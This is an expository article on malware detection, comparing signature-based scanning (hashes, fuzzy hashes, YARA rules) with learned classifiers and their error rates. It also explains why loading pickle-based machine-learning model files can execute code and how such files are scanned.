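# Signatures and Learned Classifiers in Malware Scanning, and Checking Shared Model Files Before Loading

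## What a scanner has to decide, and why loading a model can run code

A malware scanner examines a file and reports whether it is likely to do harm. People run scanners on email attachments, downloaded programs and documents, and now also trained machine-learning models. In each case, someone else made the file, and a person, or a program acting for one, must decide whether to open it. A wrong decision either deprives the user of a harmless file or exposes the computer, and whatever it can reach, to a harmful one.

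Malware, short for malicious software, is code meant to do things that a system's owner has not authorised and that damage the system's secrecy, correctness or availability. IEEE's *Malware*, a reference page, lists viruses, worms, Trojan horses, spyware and ransomware as types of malware. The payload is the part of a file that does the harm when it runs, and the rest of the file may be an ordinary document or program.

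The essay *What is Malware?* argues that whether a program counts as malware depends less on its capabilities than on how an attacker uses it. A remote-access tool does the same things whether a help desk or a thief uses it. A scanner has only the file, so it has to infer intent from what the program can do, and some harmless files will look malicious.

Static analysis means examining a file without running it. Dynamic analysis means running it, usually inside an isolated virtual machine, and watching what it does. Static analysis is the natural first step when the danger lies in opening the file at all, and static scanners mostly work in one of two ways:

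- A signature is a stored pattern that identifies known malicious files: a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), a sequence of bytes, or a rule that combines several clues. The scanner compares the file with its stored signatures and raises an alarm if one matches.
- A learned classifier is a model trained on files that people have already labelled malicious or harmless. It turns a new file into a list of numbers, computes from them a score for being malicious, and raises an alarm if the score passes a chosen threshold.

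Fred Cohen, who coined the term "computer virus", argued in 1987 that no algorithm can catch every possible virus without error. In practice, the number and kind of errors a scanner makes are what matter.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 files, 100 of them malicious and 900 harmless, with these (made-up) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
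| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Four figures describe the outcome.

- **Recall** is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags: 90 / 100 = 90%. The 10 files it let through are its false negatives.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless files that it flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that are malicious: 90 / 135, or about 67%.
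- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the malicious class: 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90), or about 0.77.

A third of the alarms in the table are false, even with a false-positive rate of 5%, because harmless files outnumber malicious ones nine to one. Precision and F1 depend on that ratio, but recall and the false-positive rate don't, as long as the files themselves are of the same kind. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here because a scanner that never flagged anything would reach 90%, compared with 94.5% for this one.

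F1 is convenient for ranking scanners, but it weighs precision and recall equally, and a scanner's users may not. Someone about to open one file on a machine full of passwords cares mostly about the 10 misses, while a team that has to investigate every alarm cares a good deal about the 45 false alarms.

All four figures also assume that the scanner finished. Scanning coverage is the share of files on which a scanner finishes and gives a verdict. If it stops with an error halfway through a file, the user still doesn't know whether that file is safe, and a table that leaves out such files makes the scanner look better than it is.

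### What a model file contains

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the model does its job. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch, uses a small image classifier as its example. The classifier's five layers each have two arrays of numbers, which PyTorch calls tensors, and the ten tensors hold 62,006 numbers in total. PyTorch keeps them in a "state dict", a dictionary that maps each layer's parameter names to their tensors. Large language models have the same kind of contents, with billions of numbers.

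A developer who wants to resume training later saves a checkpoint, which also holds the state of the training algorithm, the number of passes over the data so far and the latest error figure. Inkawhich says these files are two to three times the size of the model alone. A developer can also save the whole model as a Python object. The file then contains a path to the code that defines the model's architecture, not the code itself, and the loading program follows that path.

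Saving a model to disk requires serialization, which turns an object in a program's memory into a sequence of bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the object from those bytes. This is easy for a grid of numbers but harder for Python objects in general, since a list can contain the same object twice, contain itself, or hold instances of programmer-defined classes. The text format JSON avoids this difficulty by supporting only a few basic types, while pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can save almost anything. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, loading an untrusted pickle can let the file's author run code, whereas loading untrusted JSON does not by itself allow this.

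PyTorch saves models with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved file is usually a ZIP archive containing one pickle file, a folder of raw numbers, and small entries for the version and byte order. The pickle file records the object's structure, and the folder holds the weights. So in a typical PyTorch model of several gigabytes, nearly all the bytes are inert, and only the small pickle file can run code.

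Training is expensive, so people reuse models from model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download trained models. Hugging Face is by far the largest. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that it hosts almost 2.2 million model repositories and has billions of downloads a month. A user can often fetch and load a model with a single line of code that names the repository, and *SafePickle* notes that some software retrieves models from a remote repository without notifying the user. In those cases, somebody decided to open the file when they wrote the script, and nobody looks at the file itself.

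### A pickle file is a program

A pickle file stores a Python object as instructions for building it, rather than as a description of it. Comments in Python's own source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is a small interpreter, built into Python, that follows the instructions to build the object.

Each instruction is an opcode. The machine keeps objects in two places, the stack and the memo. Opcodes add objects to the top of the stack and remove them from it. The memo is a set of numbered slots for objects that the program will need again. If a list contains the same object twice, the memo lets both entries refer to one object after loading, rather than to two copies. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. The object on top of the stack is then the loaded object.

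The documentation of Python's *pickletools*, a module for inspecting pickles, takes the pair (1, 2) as its example. Saved as a pickle, the pair occupies ten bytes and six opcodes:

| Opcode | What it does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROTO 3 | gives the version of the format | empty |
| BININT1 1 | pushes the number 1 | 1 |
| BININT1 2 | pushes the number 2 | 1, 2 |
| TUPLE2 | takes the top two objects and pushes them back as a pair | (1, 2) |
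| BINPUT 0 | copies the top object into memo slot 0 | (1, 2) |
| STOP | takes the top object off and returns it | empty |

The module prints this listing without executing any of it, which is static analysis in miniature.

The opcodes in the table only build data. Numbers, strings, lists and similar types have their own opcodes, but most kinds of object do not, so the machine has to call outside code to build them. For example, no opcode makes `range(15)`, Python's object for the whole numbers from 0 to 14. Instead, the file contains the name `range` and the values to give it. One opcode, called GLOBAL in older versions of the format, looks up the name and puts what it finds on the stack. Other opcodes push the values. An opcode named REDUCE then takes both off the stack, calls `range` with those values, and pushes the result. This recreates the original object, but to do it Python has called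 something named in the file.

(The comments in Python's source list function calls among the things the pickle machine lacks. That is right in the sense that the machine has no functions of its own. It borrows Python's.)

The file's author chooses which classes and functions to load, and by default the pickle machine imports them without checking whether calling them has anything to do with rebuilding an object. The same two opcodes that create a range can also start another program. Looking up a name can run code even without the call, because Python executes a module's top-level code when it first imports the module. Ohayon and colleagues count 68 opcodes and list six through which a pickle can run code.

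Pickle stores functions and classes by name, without their code, so a file can call only what already exists on the computer that loads it. Hugging Face's guide for users, *Pickle Scanning*, shows that this limit gives little protection, because some of Python's built-in functions will run any code they receive as text.

The pickle machine has no loops or conditional instructions, so a scanner can read a pickle in order much more easily than an ordinary program, and can often list the names the pickle fetches without running anything. But those names refer to ordinary Python functions, which can contain loops and conditions. Static analysis of the pickle shows that a call will happen, and often with which values, but the code that determines what the call does is outside the pickle.

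Python's developers have long acknowledged this risk. In version 2.3, released in 2003, they removed the existing partial checks, and comments in the source code record the "abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. In the current documentation, they advise users to "only unpickle data you trust."

### Why harmless models make the same calls

Refusing every pickle that calls a function would mean refusing nearly every PyTorch model, including those that contain nothing but weights.

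*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a toy library. When a tensor is saved, its class specifies which function should rebuild it. The pickle file stores that function's name and the name of the file that holds the weights. On loading, pickle calls the function, which reads the weights and returns a working tensor. PyTorch's real format needs similar functions because it stores the raw numbers in a separate folder, and they must be recombined with each tensor's shape. Even PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which blocks any import outside an allowlist, has to allow the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors.

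Many models need more than that. A model saved as a whole object refers to the classes of whatever library produced it, and there are many libraries. Some functions in harmless files are also useful to an attacker. Ohayon and colleagues give the example of `getattr`, a built-in function that fetches a named attribute of an object. It appears in the settings files that Hugging Face's Transformers library saves automatically, but it could also be a step in an attack.

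### The question

Signatures are usually said to take little computation and to identify catalogued threats precisely, but to miss all others. Learned classifiers are said to detect threats in files that nobody has seen before, but to raise more false alarms. This account developed around ordinary malware, chiefly programs for personal computers, and may not hold for model files.

The usual contrast between signatures and classifiers may not hold for pickle files. A signature for an ordinary program can be long and distinctive enough to match almost nothing else. In a pickle, the obvious pattern to look for is a function's name, and a rule that matches the name will flag every file that uses it, new or old, harmful or not. Such a rule may catch unseen attacks and raise false alarms, as people usually expect a classifier to do. Classifiers, meanwhile, need examples to learn from, and malicious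 models are scarce. The dataset that Ohayon and colleagues collected from Hugging Face has 79 malicious files and 648 harmless ones.

Someone who doubts a scanner's verdict on a pickle file can sometimes get the same weights without the pickle. This isn't possible with an ordinary program, which has to run to be useful. A model's weights are only numbers, and formats such as safetensors and GGUF store them as data.

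## Writing and running signatures

Signatures differ mainly in how much a file can change before they stop matching it. A match on a cryptographic hash of the whole file, such as SHA-256, leaves almost no doubt that the file is identical to the one originally hashed. But the match fails once "a single byte changes in the target file", even if that byte has no effect on what the program does, according to *File hash signatures*, a page from the manual of ClamAV, a free antivirus engine that Cisco's Talos group maintains. ClamAV can also hash one part of a Windows program, such as a block of its code or the list of outside functions it imports, and those hashes still match when other parts of the file change.

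A fuzzy hash can match a file despite small changes anywhere in it. The hashing program cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block and joins the results into one string, so files with many blocks in common get similar strings. In ssdeep, a widely used fuzzy hashing program, the block boundaries depend on the nearby content, so inserting a few bytes changes a block or two but not the later ones. ssdeep scores the similarity of two hashes from 0 to 100, and the user chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, used ssdeep to find near-copies among public detection rules. Their best cutoff was 65, which gave an F1 of 0.77 on a deliberately hard test.

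A byte sequence covers only a fragment of the file, and the rest can change. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* represents these fragments in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte, so the word "teapot" becomes 746561706f74. In a signature, `??` matches any single byte and `*` matches any number of bytes, so one signature can cover several versions of the same code.

A short fragment may also turn up in harmless files. Rules deal with this by combining several fragments with a condition, and most people write them in a language called YARA. Here is an invented rule that looks for a harmless note about a teapot:

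```
rule Blue_Teapot_Note
{
    meta:
        description = "Invented example, matches a harmless note"
    strings:
        $a = "the blue teapot is on the shelf"
        $b = { 74 65 61 70 6F 74 ?? 32 }
        $c = /teapot number \d+/
    condition:
        filesize < 100KB and $a and ($b or $c)
}
```

The `meta` part is for human readers and doesn't affect matching. The `strings` part defines three patterns: `$a` is plain text, `$b` is a byte sequence that matches "teapot", any one byte and then "2", and `$c` is a regular expression that matches "teapot number" followed by digits. The `condition` decides whether the rule matches, and here it requires a file under 100 kilobytes that contains the sentence in `$a` and at least one of the other two patterns. The rule would still match if someone rewrote the rest of the note, but not if they changed "blue" to "green".

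A YARA rule can also test a hash. The test compares the hashes as text, so a stray space in the stored hash makes it fail on every file (Stevens, 2026, *YARA-X 1.11.0 Release*). YARA-X now warns about this.

### Why matching is cheap

A scanner checks whole-file hashes by computing the file's hash once and looking it up in a table. The lookup takes about as long with ten million signatures as with ten. ClamAV stores the file's size next to the hash, which makes the check even faster because a signature can only match a file of the same size.

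Fuzzy hashes don't have this advantage, because the scanner looks for a similar entry rather than an identical one. In the simplest version, it has to compare the new hash with every stored one.

YARA-X, the version of YARA now under active development, uses the Aho-Corasick algorithm to search for text and byte patterns together, whereas a naive scanner would reread the file for each pattern. Before scanning, the algorithm merges all the patterns into one tree, in which patterns with the same beginning share a branch. The scanner then reads the file one byte at a time and moves along the tree. When the next byte fits no branch, the scanner follows a prepared link to the longest pattern beginning that still matches the most recent bytes.

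Suppose the patterns are "teapot" and "pottery" and the file contains "teapottery". After six letters the scanner reports "teapot". The next letter can't extend that pattern, but the last three letters it read, "pot", also begin "pottery". So the scanner jumps to that point in the tree and reports "pottery" four letters later. It never goes back in the file. Scanning time depends mostly on the file's length, although a larger tree needs more memory and can be slower to read.

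Alvarez (2026), in *YARA-X just got faster*, ran the full rule set of YARA Forge, a curated public collection, over 500 random files totalling about 24 gigabytes. YARA-X took 26 seconds, or roughly 0.05 seconds per file, while the original YARA took 48 seconds. Most of the recent gain came from storing the tree more compactly. VirusTotal, a service that scans files people upload, reports in *yara-x 1.19.0* that it has run YARA-X on billions of files with tens of thousands of rules. The original YARA has received only bug fixes and security patches since Alvarez (2025), in *YARA-X is stable!*, announced version 1.0.0 of its successor. About 99% of old rules work unchanged in YARA-X, according to VirusTotal's *YARA-X 1.0.0* (2025).

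Some rules are still slow, usually because of a badly written regular expression. In tests by Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues, a rule that looks for base64 (a common way of writing binary data as text) took 45.7 seconds, while a well-built rule took 17.5. The slow rule also raised 1,337 false alarms. They call this a "double penalty" and suggest using a rule's running time as a guide to its quality, but their own figures don't support that. Across the rules they tested, the correlation between scan time and false-positive rate was −0.154, so slower rules had, if anything, slightly lower false-positive rates.

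A signature can match only if the scanner can see the right bytes. Malware often arrives archived or compressed, so the engine has to unpack it first. Static analysis doesn't run the file, but it still carries some risk because the code that unpacks hostile files has bugs. ClamAV (2026) released version 1.5.5 of the engine on November 18, fixing ten numbered vulnerabilities, eight of them in code that unpacks or reads particular file formats. Some could crash the scanner or corrupt its memory, and others could keep it running indefinitely.

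### The life of a signature

A signature begins with a malware sample. Many of ClamAV's samples come from users, who submit files that the engine missed. An analyst or a program then looks for a pattern found in the malware but not in other software.

Writing rules by hand can be slow. *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (2020) reports a test in which three malware analysts were asked to write rules for 24 malware families (groups of related malicious programs). Any rule that flagged 0.1% or more of harmless files was unacceptable. One analyst spent 78 minutes on a single family and produced a rule that flagged 11.8% of harmless files. The paper introduces AutoYara, a program that looks for byte sequences that occur together in many samples of a family. It produced useful rules for 21 of the 24 families, with few or no false alarms on more than 400,000 test files, but the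 other three families still needed an analyst.

Signatures are then tested on harmless files and released. ClamAV tests each new database for false positives and usually publishes one or two a day. A fix for a particular missed file takes longer, in most cases at least 48 hours from submission, according to ClamAV. In November 2025, users went about three days without a new daily database, and Bell (2025) confirmed on ClamAV's mailing list, in *No updates for 3 days??*, that there was a publishing problem.

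Signatures start to lose value once they are released, because attackers change or abandon their programs. The old patterns match fewer and fewer files but still take up memory. ClamAV's set had grown without limit since 2002. ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire signatures that had not matched files in its own or its partners' data for an extended period. In September 2025, before the removal, the two main database files were 163 and 62 megabytes. By December they were 85 and 22 mebibytes, about half the earlier total (ClamAV, 2025). ClamAV expected the engine to need noticeably less memory, perhaps by as much as a quarter, and promised to restore signatures if old malware came back. Until it restores a signature, it will miss files that only that signature would have caught.

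Nobody does this weeding for most public YARA rules. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 GitHub repositories and found that all but about 94,400 were copies or near-copies. People copy rules as plain files, so a correction to the original doesn't reach the copies. Half of the repositories had not been updated for at least 782 days, and the median delay between a rule's first appearance and its being copied into another repository was 4.2 years.

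They also measured how long after a malware family became public the first rule for it appeared. For WannaCry, the ransomware that made headlines in 2017, a rule appeared the same day. The first rule took 1,236 days for Emotet and 4,589 days for QakBot, a banking trojan that later delivered other malware. These delays apply only to public rules, and the method depends on file names and change notes that name the family. Antivirus companies with private signatures may have been much faster. Still, free rule collections cover famous malware well but have gaps for the rest.

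### Why alarms are usually right and misses are common

A particular 16-byte sequence will almost never appear in a harmless file by chance, because there are 2^128 possible sequences of that length. False alarms come instead from code that malware and ordinary programs share, such as a common library. Testing on harmless files removes many of those patterns before release. Because the patterns come from collected samples, a scanner misses new malware that contains none of them.

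*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with 2,700 public YARA rules. In the first set of Windows programs, the rules caught 15% of the malware and flagged 0.52% of the harmless files. In the second, the figures were 34% and 0.89%. A larger private collection would catch more. The rules missed most of the malware in the first set because the rule writers had never covered it. It wasn't too new, since it dates from before 2018 and the rules run up to November 2023.

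Precision on the second set works out to over 98%, but that set has 17,500 malicious files and only 10,000 harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 files with 100 malicious ones, like the example in the previous section, the same rules would raise about 34 correct alarms and 8 false ones, for a precision of 81%. Signatures' reputation for precision is accurate when they are narrow. Public collections also contain broad rules, and a few of those can cause most of the false alarms.

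A rule collection can miss most of the malware in a format it wasn't written for. *MARS* (2026) tested a malware-analysis system on Linux programs, among others, and found that 251 of the 298 malicious Linux programs matched no YARA rule. The collection had no rules written for the Linux program format. Only three rules matched any of the Linux files, and they matched 47 malicious files and 50 others.

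An earlier, much smaller experiment compared three kinds of signature directly. Lockett (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, took 15 well-known malware samples and 15 that had reached VirusTotal that November, and counted how many each method detected:

| Method | Well-known samples (of 15) | New samples (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
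| SHA-256 hash | 15 | 0 |
| Fuzzy hash (ssdeep) | 5 | 4 |
| YARA rules | 12 | 5 |

The result in the first row was almost guaranteed, because Lockett searched for the well-known samples in a database that already contained them and for the new ones in a database that did not yet contain them. The other rows have too few samples to rank the two methods on new malware. With 5 detections out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. (The paper also has an error in its fuzzy-hash results, where it reports 4 new samples detected but 5 correctly classified.) Most importantly, Lockett tested no harmless files, so the experiment can't show how many false alarms would accompany the 5 new detections.

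### Rules written by language models

Writing rules takes experts' time, so several groups have used language models to write them. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleLLM, a system that generates rules for detecting malicious packages in PyPI, the public collection of Python software. RuleLLM groups similar pieces of malicious code and asks a model for a rule that covers several of them. The model then reviews and merges its rules. A compiler checks each resulting rule, and the model gets up to five attempts to fix any errors.

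Checking and repairing the rules raised precision from 62.9% with the model alone to 79.2%, and recall from 56.8% to 84.3%. The full system, using GPT-4o (now long outdated), produced 763 rules, 452 of them in YARA, with a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8%.

The paper's results table omits the false-positive rate, but it can be worked out from the other figures. The test set had 1,633 malicious packages and 500 harmless ones. A recall of 91.8% means about 1,499 correct alarms, and a precision of 85.2% then implies about 260 false ones. So the rules flagged roughly 52% of the harmless packages, which were among the most popular on PyPI. (The same counts give an accuracy of 81.5%, close to the reported 81.4%.) That is too many false alarms to use the rule set as it stands on ordinary software. Some of the rules did much better than the full set. Of the 452 YARA rules, 278 had a precision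 of about 98%, and another 65 matched no malicious package.

The paper's comparison with existing YARA rules is unreliable, because the precision of 35.0% and recall of 23.4% listed for those rules would require about 710 false alarms on only 500 harmless packages.

Studies of rules for network traffic and email also suggest that writing a valid rule is much easier than writing a good one. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) had language models write rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. Up to 90% of the rules were valid in form, but experts judged only 37.5% correct and fit to deploy, mainly because the rules were not specific enough. For email, *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) found that a model's rules were about as brittle as human ones and narrower in scope. Public YARA rules written by people can also be valid but work poorly. Dectot–Le Monnier de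 Gouville and colleagues ran a standard checker on the more widely shared ones. These scored 99.45 out of 100 on average, but many either never fired or fired far too often.

Language models make it easy to write many rules and discard most of them. *Trident* (2026) generated 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples and kept the 8,648 that passed its checks. Grouping rules for the same behaviour reduced these to 704 clusters and 1,692 single rules. The main constraint then becomes finding a large and varied collection of harmless files to test on, rather than the analyst's time.

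### Do good rules generalise?

Lockett argues that signatures can catch new malware as well as known malware. On this view, a good YARA rule describes a capability, such as recording keystrokes or hiding from a debugger, and matches any program that has it.

Rules certainly do generalise to close relatives. Zhang and colleagues sorted malicious packages into groups with similar code, wrote rules from two packages in each group and tried them on the others. The rules caught 90.3% of these. But the grouping guaranteed that the test packages resembled the ones behind the rules, so the result doesn't extend to malware of a new kind. In the *SLIFER* test, 2,700 rules caught about 6,000 files in the second set, or little more than two files per rule. (The paper says 22, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

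Rules that describe a capability can match more kinds of malware, but they also match harmless programs with the same capability. One of Lockett's samples matched rules including "keylogger" and "escalate_priv", but also "IsPE32" and "IsWindowsGUI", which merely identify a 32-bit Windows program with a graphical interface. In *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, a widely shared rule that checks whether a program imports a standard Windows function for raising errors produced 372 false alarms. The rule for base64 text produced 1,337, which is about two-thirds of the harmless files if there were 2,000, as the abstract states (the introduction gives a smaller total). By contrast, a rule named SierraBravo_Two, which requires particular machine-code bytes in a particular part of the program, produced many correct matches and no false alarms.

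A rule can catch files nobody has seen before. But a rule broad enough to catch unrelated new malware will usually flag harmless software too, unless it looks for a capability that harmless programs rarely have.

Combining several broad rules can soften this trade-off. *Trident* applies its rules to records of what a program did in an isolated test environment, so it isn't static, but it faces the same difficulty. One behaviour that a language model had taken as a sign of malware also appeared in 158 of 7,006 harmless samples. The system therefore treats each match as a weak clue, and a file as more suspicious the more rules it matches. A learned classifier also adds up weak clues, but it learns their weights from labelled files.

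## Training a classifier and setting its threshold

Training a classifier means searching for a formula that gives malicious files high scores and harmless ones low scores. This requires a large collection of labelled files, and developers retrain the classifier when malware has changed enough to make the old formula unreliable.

### Collecting and labelling files

In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) describe building a public dataset of 3.2 million files. For 64 weeks, from September 2023 to December 2024, they gathered files that had just been submitted to VirusTotal for the first time. They kept 50,500 a week, half malicious and half harmless. Most were Windows programs, and the rest were Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. They also used fuzzy hashes to find and drop near-copies from the same week.

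Millions of files are too many to inspect by hand, so Joyce and colleagues based their labels on the roughly 70 antivirus engines that VirusTotal runs. They labeled a file harmless if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to one another flagged it. They discarded files that met neither condition.

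The month's delay gives vendors time to update their engines to detect new malware, and the rule of five protects against one engine's mistakes, which can be numerous. On October 18, 2025, VirusTotal received 9,981 Mac programs it had never seen before, and at least one engine flagged 67 of them. Thirty of those 67 were false alarms from Microsoft's engine (VirusTotal, 2025). If one detection had been enough to label a program malicious, nearly half of that day's malicious labels would have been wrong.

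A classifier trained on labels from antivirus engines learns to reproduce their verdicts, including their mistakes. Malware that every engine still misses after a month is labeled harmless. Files on which the engines disagree are probably the hardest to classify, but they are left out of both the training and test sets, so the test is easier than scanning files in practice.

### Features and boosted trees

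The first EMBER dataset came out in 2018, and over 600 papers have cited it. Its makers couldn't legally hand out the harmless programs, so they published a list of measurements, called features, for each file instead. EMBER2024 does the same with a longer list:

| Feature group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Whole file | size, first four bytes, entropy (how random the bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted data) |
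| Byte statistics | how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs |
| Text | matches for 76 strings and patterns |
| Headers and sections | sizes and positions of the program's parts |
| Imports and exports | functions the program borrows from other software or offers to it |
| Digital signature | number of certificates, whether the program's maker signed its own certificate |
| Parsing problems | 88 features for errors and warnings while reading the file |

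A classifier takes a fixed number of inputs, but a program can import any function. The usual solution is to hash each name to one of a fixed number of slots and record what lands there. Two names occasionally share a slot, which does little harm. A Windows program becomes a list of 2,568 numbers, only 696 of which apply to other formats.

The standard classifier for such lists is a set of boosted decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the file is larger than 300 kilobytes. Every path ends at a leaf that holds a number, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. The classifier runs the file through all the trees, adds the numbers, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−sum). For example, if three trees give +1.5, +0.9 and −0.2, the sum is 2.2 and the score is 0.90.

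Training builds the trees one at a time. At the start, every file has the same score. The algorithm calculates each file's error, which is its label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus its current score. It then builds a tree that predicts these errors from the features, adds the tree's output, usually scaled down, to the running sum, and calculates the errors again before building the next tree. Files that already have the right score have errors near zero, so later trees mostly correct files whose scores are still wrong.

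A tree applies its tests in sequence, so it can treat the same clue differently in different files. For example, high entropy may count much more in a small unsigned program than in a signed installer. A YARA rule can also combine clues this way, but a person has to think of the combination first.

Joyce and colleagues used 500 trees with up to 64 leaves each, and required at least 100 training files per leaf so that a tree couldn't memorise individual files. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their classifier caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set, which covered the 12 weeks after the training period.

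### Reading the raw bytes

Boosted trees can use only the features that somebody thought to include. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, tried to do without them. Their neural network, MalConv, takes the program's bytes as one sequence of up to about two million steps and processes it in four stages:

1. It replaces each byte with eight numbers, which training chooses. A byte's numerical value means little by itself (byte 65 isn't "more" than byte 64), and this lets the network treat bytes as similar when they play similar roles.
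2. It slides a set of pattern detectors, called filters, over windows of about 500 bytes. A second set of filters produces a number between 0 and 1 for each result, which works like a volume control.
3. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the file. A suspicious pattern therefore counts the same at the start as at the end.
4. A last, small group of layers turns these maximum responses into one score.

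Training adjusts the network's roughly one million numbers together to reduce errors on labelled files. The network reads raw bytes, so files don't have to be parsed first. This is convenient because malicious programs are often malformed, and because the same approach works on other formats. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces research on raw-byte classifiers from MalConv to work on PDF files and transformers, the type of network behind language models.

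*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 classifiers trained on the same Windows programs. On test files from the same period, boosted trees and MalConv both reached an F1 of 0.99. On an ordinary processor, the trees took about 0.14 seconds per file, mostly to extract the features, and MalConv took about 0.02 (both times are calculated from the paper's speed scores). But the trees are much easier to retrain, and training them took four minutes with the features already extracted. *EXE-Bench* left out transformers because earlier work had found them no more accurate than networks like MalConv and almost seven times as slow as MalConv itself.

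### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, so a recall figure is meaningful only alongside its false-positive rate. Researchers therefore compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate. That rate has to be very low because nearly all the files a scanner checks are harmless.

Let p be the share of files that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Right alarms make up p × r of all files, and false alarms make up (1 − p) × f, so:

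precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one file in 1,000 is malicious and the scanner catches 95% of the malware. Among a million files, 1,000 are malicious and the scanner flags 950 of them. The number of false alarms depends on f:

| False-positive rate | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
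| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

The top row is close to the EMBER2024 result, which looks excellent on a test set that is half malware. On these million files, the same classifier would raise more than ten false alarms for every correct one. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill.

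The table optimistically keeps recall at 95% in every row. With a real classifier, a stricter threshold also misses more malware. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) reports 93.47% recall for its best system at a false-positive rate of 1.45%, but only 59.15% at 0.1%. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, the stricter threshold would raise precision from about 6% to 37%, but the system would miss about two in five malicious files.

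Papers often summarise a classifier with the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can hide large differences at strict thresholds. Basciano and colleagues' best system had an AUC of 0.9946, and a simpler version had 0.9943. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simpler version caught 46.59% of the malware, over 12 percentage points less than the best system.

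To set a threshold, developers score harmless files that were not used in training and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more of them than they can accept. This takes many files. Basciano and colleagues had 2,785, so a limit of 1% allowed 27 false alarms. On new harmless files, these thresholds gave false-positive rates between 0.95% and 1.91% for different versions. Their 0.1% figure is based on six harmless files, and they say that a threshold at that level would need tens of thousands. A rate of 0.01% would need even more, since 100,000 harmless files would produce only about ten false alarms.

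A threshold also applies only to the exact model it was set for. When Basciano and colleagues compressed one version to fit on a laptop, it still ranked files nearly as well (AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.983), but at the old threshold its recall dropped from 90% to 52%.

### When the test is too easy

If developers split their files at random, the training and test sets come from the same months and often contain versions of the same program. The classifier is then tested on close relatives of malware it was trained on, which is less likely to happen with malware that appears later. Copies make this worse. Basciano and colleagues started with 57,293 malicious programs from the public BODMAS dataset and had 11,562 left after keeping one file for each distinct body of code.

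Differences between the two collections can also reveal which files are malicious. In a pilot test by Basciano and colleagues, the year in which a program was compiled separated malicious from harmless files with an AUC of 0.83. This separation reflected where the files had come from, so they removed dates from the data. *MARS* found a similar shortcut in its own test set, where 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs for Intel-type processors were malicious but only 14% of the 64-bit ones. A classifier given only the processor type reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless files correctly passed) of 86.9%. With four more surface facts, such as file size and whether the program was signed, it reached 93.6% without using any code.

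Joyce and colleagues avoided the random split by testing only on later weeks. They also built a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no engine initially flagged. The classifier's AUC was 0.997 on the ordinary test set (the paper's text gives 0.995) and 0.954 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware. With the challenge files, a harmless file therefore outscored a malicious one roughly nine to fifteen times as often as in the ordinary test, depending on which of the two ordinary AUC figures is used.

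Joyce and colleagues put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall occurred because precision drops as malware becomes rarer. The ordinary test has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while the challenge test has nearly 50 harmless files for each malicious one. The same problem affects their test on 75 malware families that were absent from training. The area there was 0.899, which they read as a clear decline, but malware made up less than 1% of the files, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to the families being new.

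### Decay and retraining

Classifiers lose accuracy as malware and ordinary software change, a process known as concept drift. To measure it, Ponte and colleagues trained every classifier on Windows programs from 2017 or earlier and set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate where the design allowed it. Without changing the thresholds, they then tested the classifiers on 125,921 programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022, in ten four-month periods.

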